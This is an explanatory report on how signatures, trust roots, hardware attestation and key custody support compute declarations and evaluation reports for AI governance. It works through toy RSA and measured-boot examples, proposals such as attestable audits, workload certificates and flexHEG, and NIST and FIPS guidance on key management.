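# Trust roots and key custody for attestations of AI compute use and evaluations

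## What does a signature on a compute declaration or an evaluation report prove?

An attestation is a signed factual claim that a device or an organisation makes so that others can check it. Proposals for governing AI mostly concern two kinds. In a compute declaration, a developer states how many operations were used to train a model. In an evaluation report, a tester states what a model could and could not do. Legal duties already depend on the compute figure. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, as Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use.

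The relying party is whoever checks an attestation and acts on it, such as a regulator, a customer or another state. It was probably not in the data centre during the training run and did not sit in on the tests, so it has to decide how much to believe based on a file and a signature.

### Signing and checking one declaration

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model for 60 days on 16,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and on average the run achieved 40% of that. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, gives a formula for such cases: C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so

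C = 16,000 × 5,184,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 operations,

which is more than three times the EU threshold. The chips in the example are ordinary ones for this trade. The annex puts the peak of an H100, a common Nvidia accelerator, at 989 trillion operations a second, or just under 10^15.

To sign the declaration, the developer first computes its hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, and a good function makes it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash. The developer also has a key pair, which is two mathematically related numbers. It keeps the signing key secret and publishes the public key. The developer combines the hash with the signing key to produce the signature. The relying party then hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches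 that hash.

A toy version with small numbers shows the whole procedure. Writing the digits of the declaration's figures in a row (16000 chips, exponent 15, 40%, 60 days, 3.3 and exponent 25) gives the number 160001540603325. Dividing that number by 33 leaves a remainder of 3, which serves as the toy hash. In RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, one possible key pair for 33 has the public exponent 3 and the secret exponent 7.

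- Signing: 3^7 = 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 9 on division by 33. The signature is 9.
- Checking: 9^3 = 729, which leaves a remainder of 3. That matches the hash.

Suppose someone changes one digit so that the total reads 3.3 × 10^24 and the run falls below the threshold. The new row of figures leaves a remainder of 2, but the signature still yields 3, so the check fails. To pass the check, the forger would need a new signature over 2, which requires the secret exponent.

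Numbers this small give no protection. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret exponent. Real RSA keys use a modulus of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor. The toy hash is also weak. If the forger changes two digits to write 3.4 × 10^24, the remainder is still 3 and the old signature passes. Cryptographers call two files with the same hash a collision, and a signature is only as secure as its hash function's resistance to collisions.

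Suppose next that nobody tampers with anything, but the meter that counts the chips covers only one of the data centre's four halls and reads 4,000. The developer enters that number, honestly or not, and the formula gives 8.3 × 10^24, well under the threshold. The new row of figures has the toy hash 31 and the signature 4. The relying party computes 4^3 = 64, finds the remainder 31, and the check succeeds. The signature is computed only from the file, so it is valid even though the declared figure is too low by a factor of four.

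### Four claims that people run together

A reader who says that a declaration "is signed and therefore reliable" has made four separate claims, and they rest on different things.

| Claim | What supports it | How it fails in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The text is unaltered | Hash and signature | Someone finds a collision |
| This key signed it | Signature | Someone works out the secret exponent |
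| This body controls the key | Certification and custody | An employee copies the key |
| What the text says is true | Measurement and audit | The meter misses three halls |

Cryptography takes care of the top two rows, provided the algorithms are sound. It does much less for the others.

A public key does not show who holds it, so another body signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a particular holder. Someone must vouch for that body's key in turn, which creates a certificate chain. The chain must end at a trust root (also called a trust anchor), which is a public key, together with the body behind it, that the relying party accepts without further proof. The relying party may accept it because a law designates it or because the key came built into its software.

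A certificate also reflects only the situation on the day it was issued. If an employee copies the signing key a month later, the chain still leads to the same trust root and the copy produces valid signatures. Key custody, the physical and organisational control of a key throughout its life, is therefore important. Signers typically keep the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates the key, signs with it, and is designed never to release it in readable form. An HSM protects the key from theft, but it doesn't check whether the contents of a declaration are true, so it will sign one that lists 4,000 chips or one that lists 16,000.

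A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare it to a black box on a remote machine that keeps code and data out of reach of the people who run the machine. A TEE can also sign a report of which code it is running, with a key that the chip's maker has certified. This makes it harder to lie about the software, to the extent that the chip's keys can be trusted.

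Whether the declaration is true depends first on what the developer counted. The European Commission tells providers to include the compute used to generate synthetic training data that they keep private, including discarded samples. They may leave out evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger parent model that they distil into a smaller one. The estimate must, in the provider's best judgement, be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. A declared 3.3 × 10^25 could therefore mean an actual figure between about 2.3 and 4.3 × 10^25, and even an honest declaration of 8.3 × 10^24 could describe a run slightly above the threshold.

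An auditor can compare the figure with a second formula from the same annex. For some dense language models, which use every parameter to process each token (word fragment), training takes C ≈ 6 · P · D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 13.8 trillion tokens comes to about 3.3 × 10^25, so a declaration of 8.3 × 10^24 for that model would look odd. But the developer usually supplies the parameter and token counts as well. For two of the eight models in its annex, the Commission itself took the hours of chip use from the developers' published descriptions.

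Independent instruments would help only partly. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, power meters that detect tampering could attest remotely to their own readings and integrity. They could not attest to what the chips were computing. The brief also says that self-reporting, which is part of oversight rules in the EU, the United States and China, does not replace outside verification.

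Even a perfect signature on the 60-day run also cannot show whether the developer did another run that it never mentioned. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use "declared" to mean self-reported, and they divide verification into checking the declared uses of large-scale computing and making sure that there are no undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually do both, with chip features, external sensors, whistleblower programmes and other means, but many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

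The same applies to evaluation reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of verification methods, rates self-reported results as easy to obtain but says they provide "very little confidence" on their own. An outside evaluator removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the developer may submit a tamer model than the one it sells, and the evaluator would then sign an honest report about the wrong model. Tlaie and Farrell propose that evaluators check the submitted model's hash or signature before testing, which ties the report to one exact file. Someone must still show that customers get the same file. The catalogue suggests having a TEE hash the model's weights and code during training, evaluation and deployment so that a verifier can compare the hashes. It estimated that this method was one to four years from use and left open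 whether the TEEs on existing AI chips are secure enough.

### Devices and organisations as signers

An organisation signs what its staff have decided to state, such as that a run took 3.3 × 10^25 operations or that a model failed a certain test, while a device signs what it has measured or loaded, without anyone reading the text first. Some designs need both kinds of signature. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes one for public agencies that use a model to help score grant applications. When the system starts, the processor hashes the running code, the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the security settings into one measurement. It signs this together with the time and a nonce, a fresh value that prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. The certificate chain for the processor's key leads to the chip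 maker. The agency signs a list of approved hashes when it adopts its policy and places the list in a transparency log, a public record to which entries can only be added. An outside verifier then compares the signed measurement with the list to check that the system ran what the agency had approved.

Someone who steals one chip's key can forge any report in that chip's name, listing code it never loaded and readings it never took. The harm from one stolen chip key is limited, though. If each of the 16,000 accelerators signed its own count, one chip would account for about 2.1 × 10^21 operations, and bringing the whole run under 10^25 would require more than 11,000 chips to report zero. Stealing a key that the maker uses to certify chips would do far more harm, because the thief could certify devices that don't exist. A likely thief is the operator of the data centre, which has constant physical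 access to the chips and may be the party whose conduct the readings are supposed to document.

A stolen organisation key has no such limit, because its holder can sign any figure or finding in the organisation's name. A developer can already understate its own run with its own key, but it could use a stolen evaluator's key to give itself a clean report. An outsider with the developer's key could file a false declaration to embarrass the developer. Once the theft is known, the developer can disown its genuine declarations along with the forged ones, unless an independent record shows when each was signed.

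### Who signs such documents today

Ansari reviewed the documentation of four vendors in 2026 and found that three of them, Amazon, OpenAI and Google, offered tools for evaluating models, but that none of the three cryptographically signed the results. OpenAI has scheduled its tools for closure on 30 November. Ansari estimates that producing results outsiders could verify still needs roughly five to ten years of research. Anthropic and Google already sign a model's intermediate reasoning so that their own systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back, but outsiders cannot use those signatures to establish where a text came from. The survey covers hosted services, so it does not show whether independent evaluators sign the reports they publish.

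Newer tools have the same gap. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a common format for testing AI agents. The protocol's current release writes its reports as unsigned files, which anyone who handles them could edit. Its developers plan to add hashes of the test plan, agent version and model identifiers, as well as signatures over the finished report.

European law requires signatures in a narrow setting. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, governs the evaluations of general-purpose models that the Commission conducts and the proceedings that may end in a fine. Documents sent digitally to or from the Commission under these rules must bear at least one qualified electronic signature. If the Commission cannot verify a signature, it treats the document as never received, though it must tell the sender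 and allow time for a correction. According to Bundesdruckerei, the German state printer, such a signature belongs to a natural person, makes later changes noticeable, and rests on a certificate that shows who signed.

The drafters evidently did not expect the signature alone to prove that the submitter had authority or that the information was true. A company that answers the Commission's preliminary findings must also enclose written proof that the person submitting the answer may act for it. A separate clause requires the company to submit information that is correct, complete and not misleading.

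Those signing rules do not extend to routine filings. A developer with a run of 3.3 × 10^25 operations would notify the European Commission through EU SEND, an online platform that providers must also use for incident reports and the safety reports due under the EU's code of practice. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that the platform ensures the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of what providers share. That protects the file during delivery, but a foreign regulator who later obtains a copy needs a signature on the file itself, and the Commission's description of the platform does not mention one.

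*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of common technical standards for AI governance, proposes that developers publish manifests with hashes and signatures covering the model version, datasets, evaluation metrics and audit documents. Either the producer or an accredited third party would sign. Regulators would then "only need to trust the integrity of the verification chain". This seems too strong, because if the producer signs its own metrics, the regulator must still take the producer's word for them, even when the chain is intact. The paper is more convincing when it calls the manifest a minimum baseline, to which audits and spot checks can add.

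### Generation, custody and signing

Where a signature is used, the claim that one particular body controls the key depends on how people carry out three tasks: generation, custody and signing. Generation means making the secret number (the 7 in the toy example) from randomness that nobody can guess, in a way that satisfies others that no copy left the room. Custody means keeping the key, perhaps for many years, where its owner can use it and nobody can take it. Signing means deciding which files to apply the key to.

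Generating a signing key, guarding it and controlling what it signs are separate tasks, and any one of them can fail even if the others are done well. A securely generated key may end up on a stolen laptop. A well-guarded hardware security module (HSM) may sign a false declaration of 4,000 chips because an authorised employee submitted it. Different bodies may also be responsible for each task. For example, a chip maker can generate a key inside a processor that a data-centre operator then keeps on its premises, while software that a regulator approved determines what the key signs.

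## How do chips sign evidence about AI workloads, and how far can their keys be trusted?

In remote attestation, a chip signs a report of the software it has loaded, and someone elsewhere checks that report before relying on the machine. Cloud companies already sell this to customers who want to keep the host from accessing their data. Using it for AI governance would be harder, because the party being checked would often own the machine that signs the report.

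### One report, from the factory to the check

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to test a developer's model in the developer's own data centre. The machine used for the test has a host processor, which runs the operating system and manages the job, and a GPU (graphics processing unit), the most common kind of accelerator. The evaluator wants evidence that both are running the agreed software.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's design, describes how Nvidia fuses a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory and signs a certificate for it. Intel similarly builds secrets into its host processors and certifies keys that depend on them. Outsiders have to take each company's word that it generated the keys properly and kept no copies.

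When the machine starts, it goes through a measured boot. The machine hashes each piece of software before running it and folds the hash into a register. Software can add to the register but cannot set it back, short of restarting the machine. The toy hash from the signing example (the remainder on division by 33) shows how this works. Suppose the firmware, which is the low-level code that starts the chip, has the measurement 5, the operating system 2 and the test program 7. The register starts at 0, and at each step the machine writes the new measurement after the old value and takes the remainder:

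- Firmware: 05 leaves 5.
- Operating system: 52 leaves 19.
- Test program: 197 leaves 32.

If the developer loads an altered operating system with the measurement 3, the register ends at 9. If the original three pieces load in the order 2, 5, 7, it ends at 26. Measured boot lets the altered system run but leaves a record that the system cannot erase. Many chips also have secure boot, which blocks firmware that lacks an approved signature from starting.

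The evaluator sends a nonce, say 6. The chip appends it to the register value, 32, to get 326, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 33. The chip signs 29 by raising it to its secret exponent, 7, and the result leaves 17 when divided by 33. The evaluator computes 17^3 = 4,913, which also leaves 29, so the signature is valid. If the developer reused this report a week later, when the nonce was 1, the evaluator would expect 321, which leaves 24, and the old signature would fail because it still gives 29.

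According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, an attestation needs a valid signature over a fresh nonce, a signing key that leads to the maker's root, and a measurement that matches an expected value the relying party trusts. Someone who reads a register value of 32 can't interpret it without knowing what value the approved software should produce.

An Nvidia GPU's certificate chain contains five certificates. The GPU supplies the two closest to the report, and Nvidia's driver software supplies the other three, up to the root. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes how the verifier then uses an online Nvidia service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. The expected values for the GPU's firmware come in separate signed files, each with its own certificate chain.

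The host processor produces a second report. On machines with Nvidia's recent Blackwell GPUs and Intel's TDX technology, it covers the virtual machine, an isolated software computer in which the job runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the relying party checks the two reports together. The GPU releases the session keys for its protected mode only after its attestation chain passes the check.

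| | Accelerator (Nvidia GPU) | Host processor (Intel) |
|---|---|---|
| Who puts the secret in the chip | Nvidia, at manufacture | Intel, at manufacture |
| Who certifies the key | Nvidia | Intel |
| What the report covers | GPU firmware and settings | Software in the virtual machine at launch |
| Who supplies the expected values | Nvidia | Whoever approved the software, such as the evaluator |
| Who can revoke the key | Nvidia | Intel |

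The evaluator appears once in this table. Two companies control nearly everything else, and either could make a genuine chip look invalid by revoking its certificate. A domestic regulator can probably accept that, but a rival state would have to let a foreign company decide which of its chips count as genuine.

### What the report leaves out

The host's report describes software at launch. Baker and colleagues, who studied verification between states, want stronger evidence because a developer could load approved firmware for a check and replace it afterwards. They suggest a hardware counter that would advance whenever the device ran without properly signed firmware, or attestation requests sent at random times with little time to answer.

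The report also does not show where the machine is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes this point and proposes recognising a GPU by small timing differences in its memory, then tying that fingerprint to a place in the network. Recognising a GPU this way needs no key from the maker. Another method uses the chip's key and the speed of light. If a server in London sends a challenge and receives the signed answer within 2 milliseconds, the chip that signed it is at most 300 kilometres away.

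*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the hardware companion to *Beyond Training*, grades 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and rates this second method as feasible in the near term. It cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. But the method assumes that the key has stayed in the chip. Someone who had copied the key could answer from a laptop in London while the chip ran in another country.

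### An audit that nobody has to see

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working version of an attested evaluation, designed for parties that do not trust one another. The developer won't hand over the model's weights. The auditor won't show the developer the test questions, because seeing them would make cheating easy. The user wants to know that the model answering today is the one the auditor tested. All of this has to run on infrastructure that belongs to someone else.

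A trusted execution environment (TEE) stands between them:

1. The TEE starts from a published software image and generates a fresh key pair for encryption. The hardware signs a report that contains the image's measurement and the new public key.
2. The developer checks the report and sends the weights, encrypted so that only this TEE can read them. The auditor does the same with the test code and the dataset, which it has agreed with the regulator.
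3. The TEE runs the tests and releases a single aggregate result. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the audit, and the statement goes into a transparency log.
4. When the model goes into service, another TEE fetches the log entries and shuts down if the hash of the model it receives doesn't match. It then returns each answer with a signed statement linking the model, the audit result, the user's prompt and the answer.

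The encryption key lasts for one session. The signing key belongs to the hardware vendor, so neither the auditor nor the developer signs anything in this design. A user who reads the log can confirm that a model with a certain hash scored 51.4% on a test with a certain hash, but still needs the regulator or the auditor to vouch that the test with that hash is a good one.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in a Nitro Enclave, a type of TEE from Amazon's cloud division AWS. To fit the model into memory, the team quantised it, storing each weight in 4 bits, which reduced its accuracy somewhat. For comparison, they ran the same quantised model outside the enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU. Each set-up answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries, scored by similarity to a reference) and ToxicChat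 (user messages, some of which try to provoke harmful replies).

| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the paper's own prices, inference in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's headline figure for the enclave, 21.7 times, is actually the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). An audit that generated a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and under an hour and a half on the GPU.

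Little of the delay comes from attestation. Running in the enclave was 10% slower than running on the same number of cores without it, and roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. Most of the slowdown came from running without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with TEE support would reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. They noted in 2025 that such GPUs could not yet work together in protected mode, and Ansari's hardware taxonomy repeated the point in April 2026. That limit seems to be easing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from August 2026, describes encrypted links between the GPUs of one system, though that is still a much smaller scale than a training run across 16,000 accelerators.

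The design lets a developer audit a compressed version of a model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the first came from the second. Schnabl and colleagues regard the audit of the compressed version as a valid approximation. There is reason for caution, since the two versions differed by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU, though this was partly because the GPU run also used a different context size. The signature proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the full one. On a test for dangerous capabilities, a compressed model might score lower for reasons unrelated to safety.

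In this prototype, AWS both rents out the machine and supplies the enclave technology, so the cloud provider is also the trust root. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several vendors so that each reader can pick the attestation they trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off as genuine, but it also puts the model weights and test questions on more machines, and one broken TEE is enough to leak them.

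Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has already used existing TEEs in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools.

### Tying an agent's record to a machine

An audit lasts hours or days, but an AI agent in service may act continuously for months. Its operator can keep a signed log of what the agent did, on whose authority and with what outcome. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) calls each record in such a log an action evidence package. The agent's own software writes these records, so a record can still carry a valid signature after someone has swapped the model or disabled a safety filter.

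Sokolov's remedy is to have the hardware sign the record's outcome and the machine's state together. The system hashes the outcome with a fresh nonce and passes the hash to the platform's security chip. The chip includes the hash in the attestation report it signs, along with the registers from the measured boot. One register also holds a measurement of the model. A reviewer can then see which approved state the machine was in when it produced that outcome.

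The roles follow an existing internet standard for attestation, which separates the body that appraises the evidence from the relying party that acts on the verdict. Sokolov adds a short vocabulary that lets non-specialists read the result. It labels an action as authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate based on the record, and the platform as attested, contested or expired. The worrying combination is "authorised, contested", where the log looks clean but the hardware evidence contradicts it.

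Sokolov's four test cases gave the intended results. A good report with a fresh nonce resolved to "attested", a changed model measurement gave "contested", and an old report replayed against a new nonce gave "expired". A forged outcome paired with a valid report failed the signature check. But the security chip was a software emulator on one workstation, the agent's record was synthetic, and the model measurement was a stand-in for the hash of a real model. The experiment therefore supports the protocol's logic but did not test the security of any real chip.

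Even with real hardware, an auditor often couldn't repeat the computation. Language models usually pick words with some randomness, so a second run on the same prompt may give a different answer. The auditor would have to rely on the signature, which would show only that a particular outcome came with a particular machine state.

### Certificates for everything a chip does

Both designs cover only work the developer chose to submit. A regulator enforcing a limit on training also needs to know about work the developer would rather not disclose. Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates for this purpose. Chips would sign a statement of how they produced each result. A certificate could state that a model came from particular code and data, or that a text came from a particular model and prompt.

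The proposal relies on secure boot, which would let the chip start only with approved system software. That software would issue the certificates. Before each job, the developer would declare whether it was training or running a model and which parts of memory would hold the weights and the data. The software would check the declaration against what happened, or sign a log for the verifier to examine later. Baker and colleagues list this check among the open problems, because a developer could disguise a forbidden model's weights as harmless-looking output.

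A developer might also issue honest certificates and then delete the awkward ones. They describe four ways to notice:

- **A counter.** The chip keeps a count of its certificates in storage that the developer cannot edit. If the signed count is 12 and the developer hands over 11, one is missing.
- **Memory that stays on.** The chip keeps the certificates in working memory and never loses power. The verifier gives it a password at start-up and asks for it back later, so that a restart would show.
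- **Compute accounting.** Each certificate states how much chip time the job used, and the total has to match what the data centre could have done.
- **Licensing.** The chip hands in its certificates at intervals and loses some of its functions if no receipt comes back.

The earlier example illustrates accounting. In 60 days, 16,000 accelerators provide 23.04 million chip-hours. If the developer provides certificates for 17.28 million, 5.76 million are missing, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for the same period. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for a hidden run of 8.3 × 10^24 operations. This calculation works only if the verifier knows from another source how many chips there are and can assume that they ran almost all the time. If the developer could pass off 4,000 busy chips as idle, it could account for the missing chip-hours without revealing the run.

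The certificates would also have to cover the whole cluster. Otherwise, a developer could connect a few chips without the special software to thousands that have it, and move the sensitive work to those few. Compliant chips would therefore require a certificate from neighbouring chips before exchanging data with them.

Baker and colleagues say that a limited version of workload certificates already exists as open-source software. In *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees for AI, Petrie and Aarne (2025) report that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have been working on TEE-based records of how a model was trained. The comprehensive version of workload certificates, in which no certificate can go missing, so far exists only as a design.

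### A second processor to watch the first

Workload certificates require the verifier to trust a chip that its maker optimised for speed. Petrie and Aarne propose moving the checking into separate hardware. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) adds a "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator and checks its activity against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both reveals or reacts to physical tampering.

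In the stronger version, the guarantee processor sits in the accelerator's data path, so the checks don't rely on the accelerator's own reports. One practical way to do this is to replace the network card that the accelerator uses to exchange data with other machines. The processor's design would be open source so that outsiders could look for back doors. Baker and colleagues add that someone would have to confirm that the open component controls the chip and is not a decoy.

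"Flexible" means that the rules could be changed by signed update. The device would accept an update only if enough stakeholders on a list fixed in advance had approved it. Chip makers would lose the power they normally have today to decide alone which firmware their chips accept, and whoever draws up the list would have considerable influence over what the devices enforce.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish two strengths of enclosure. An enclosure that shows visible traces of tampering is enough for checking past work, because a developer who tampered with it would risk discovery. A promise about future work, such as never training above some limit, needs a stronger enclosure, because the developer might one day break the device open and not care who notices. The enclosure would then have to disable the accelerator permanently before the developer could get past the rules or extract the keys.

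They wanted these devices in large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres now being built. Their own estimates make that unlikely for hardware built into the accelerator. They expect it to take 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones at the frontier. If chipmakers had started when the paper came out in April 2025, the changeover would finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Devices added to existing accelerators could arrive sooner but would be easier to detach. Firmware updates would be among the quickest options, but they would need the chip designer's help and would inherit the chip's existing weaknesses.

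Ansari's taxonomy lists flexHEGs as still needing research and development, along with the chip-level counting of operations that many treaty proposals rely on. Ansari compares three ways to do that counting. The first would spread thousands of small security blocks over the chip, each with its own public key fixed in silicon, which would make it hard to change the algorithm later. The second would use a guarantee processor in an enclosure. The third and cheapest would reuse the performance counters that an H100 already has. Nvidia built those for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest choice against a developer who wants to cheat. Ansari recommends them for cooperative domestic providers in the near term, and enclosed processors for international agreements.

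### When the owner of the chip is the suspect

So far, this section has assumed that the signing key stays in the chip, but since 2025 researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a machine can expose attestation keys. Ansari cites the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body for TEEs, for the view that sophisticated physical attacks are generally out of scope. The taxonomy also quotes a RAND report on the H100, whose security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

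This limit is reasonable for the original customers. A bank that rents a server from a cloud company worries about malicious software and a few dishonest employees, and the cloud company has its own reasons to keep intruders out of the building. But a developer under investigation owns the building and can take its time dismantling a server.

As the earlier example showed, one exposed chip key barely changes a compute total. But an evaluation may run on a single machine, and anyone who has that machine's key can sign a report that the agreed model passed the agreed test, even if a different model took it or no test took place. Revocation helps only after the chip maker learns which key was exposed.

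Baker and colleagues give further reasons to doubt today's chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Security experts they interviewed favoured a separate part of the chip devoted to security, like a built-in HSM, which leading AI chips lack. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. But Baker and colleagues don't rule out that existing mechanisms are secure enough.

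Ansari's taxonomy is less pessimistic because it takes into account who the attacker is. Commercial firms that want to avoid paperwork will mostly look for software weaknesses, many of which can be dealt with by signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot. Well-funded non-state groups can also attack some chips physically. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart, but even they would find it impractical to open thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari therefore thinks the goal should be to make cheating cost commercial and non-state attackers more than compliance, and to ensure that a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence an inspector can find later, rather than to make chips tamper-proof. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

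A rough calculation supports this for compute totals. In the running example, more than 11,000 of the 16,000 accelerators would have to report zero to bring the 60-day run under the EU threshold. If tampering with 11,000 chips left marks, an inspector who examined five chips at random would have about a 99.7% chance of finding at least one tampered chip (1 − (5,000/16,000)^5).

The same approach is much less effective for evaluations. If the developer has opened one chip to forge one report, an inspector who examines 300 of the 16,000 chips has a less than 2% chance of picking it. Evaluators could improve those odds by accepting reports only from a few named machines and keeping those machines under seals or cameras. All of these figures assume that tampering leaves marks, and someone would have to build and test an enclosure with that property.

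Ansari's later paper *Beyond Training* is more pessimistic about states, finding none of 20 mechanisms for deployed systems adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. The hardware taxonomy rates attestation on commercial TEEs as near-term, but attestation that could withstand such an adversary as still requiring research.

Inspecting for tampering also misses anything that was already in the chip when it left the factory. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states, because one back door in the design could spread through an entire production run. If a verifier also distrusts the designer, Baker and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of chips apart layer by layer and comparing them under a microscope with the published design. The designer would also have to lose its usual power to sign firmware updates, and the two sides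 would work out the expected boot measurements together. These measures would be slow and expensive, and the designer would have to disclose much that it now keeps secret. This is one reason some proposals try to do without a chip that both sides must trust.

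## How should an organisation generate and hold a signing key?

An organisation that signs declarations or evaluation reports can choose the device that generates its key, decide who is present when the key is made, and replace the key when it wants. Suppose an evaluator needs a new key to sign its reports.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on managing such a key from creation to destruction. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) divides a key's life into five states and requires the owner to record every move between them. It is a draft of the sixth revision, and comments on it closed in February 2026. The fifth revision, published in May 2020, applies until NIST finalises the sixth.

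| State | What the owner may do with a signing key |
|---|---|
| Pre-activation | Prove that it holds the key, but sign no documents |
| Active | Sign |
| Suspended | Nothing, for example during an investigation or the signer's long absence |
| Compromised | Nothing, and destroy the key at once |
| Destroyed | Nothing, though records about the key may remain |

### Randomness and certified devices

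If a program derives a 256-bit key from a starting value of only 32 bits, it can produce only about 4.3 billion different keys. A computer that tries a million keys a second can try them all in about 72 minutes. HSMs therefore draw their randomness from a physical source, such as electrical noise, and buyers usually look for a certificate showing that a laboratory has tested the device.

The main standard is FIPS 140-3, which the US government uses for cryptographic modules. Fiset, Ounsworth and colleagues note in *Evidence Encoding for Hardware Security Modules* (2026) that the standard limits a module to approved algorithms, sets requirements for its sources of randomness and mandates extensive self-tests at start-up. Its four levels differ mostly in how well the module resists an attacker with physical access.

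| Level | Physical protection | Who may operate the module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts only | Left largely to the host system |
| 2 | Seals or locks that show tampering | Someone who proves an authorised role |
| 3 | High probability of detecting and responding to physical access | An identified individual |
| 4 | Very high probability of detecting penetration from any side, followed by immediate erasure of keys | An individual with two kinds of proof, such as a password and a token |

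At Level 3 and above, a secret key may enter or leave the module only if it is encrypted, sent over a trusted channel, or split into pieces that different people hold. Level 4 also requires protection against extreme voltages and temperatures, which attackers can use to make a chip malfunction.

These tests cover only the module, not how an organisation chooses its operators or what it uses the module to sign. At Level 2, as Barker and Barker point out, security also depends on how alert and trustworthy the operators are. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the module is running in its certified configuration, since many HSMs let their owners switch off the restrictions to gain speed or extra functions.

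Certification can also miss a flaw in key generation. In October 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Matúš Nemec and colleagues, described a flaw, now known as ROCA, in a software library from the chip maker Infineon that generated RSA keys inside smart cards and security chips. Some of those products were certified under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of the current standard, and under the international Common Criteria scheme. The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012.

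An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, like the 3 and 11 behind the toy modulus 33. Infineon's library saved time by building primes according to a pattern. A large prime divided by 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7) can leave 48 possible remainders, but the library's primes could leave only 12, because it always chose a remainder that some power of 65,537 also leaves. It applied the same restriction to a far larger product of small primes, which left so few possible remainders that an attacker could work out the secret primes. Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 140 processor-years, or $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on roughly three quarters of a million identity cards.

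The weak keys produced valid signatures, so a self-test that signed and checked a message would have succeeded. But the pattern carried over to the public modulus, where anyone could test for it in a fraction of a second. An evaluator should therefore run independent checks on a new public key before anybody relies on it. These checks catch only known patterns, and in 2016 outsiders would not have known to look for this one.

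### Evidence that the key came from the device

The evaluator must also show others where its key came from. Fiset and colleagues are writing a common format for this at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Their July 2026 draft adapts the remote attestation that processors use. As with processors, the verifier, which might be an auditor or a certificate authority (a body that issues certificates), supplies a nonce and checks a signed report whose certificate chain usually leads to the device's maker. But the HSM reports on a key it holds as well as on its own firmware. The evaluator's staff specify which key, and the HSM signs the report with a separate attestation key that it uses only to sign such reports.

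The draft includes a sample report from a fictional HSM that holds two keys. The first is a signing key that the HSM generated internally. It has never been exportable and cannot leave the device in readable form. The second is exportable and may leave in readable form. An evaluator could truthfully say that both keys are "in an HSM", but a verifier should accept only the first.

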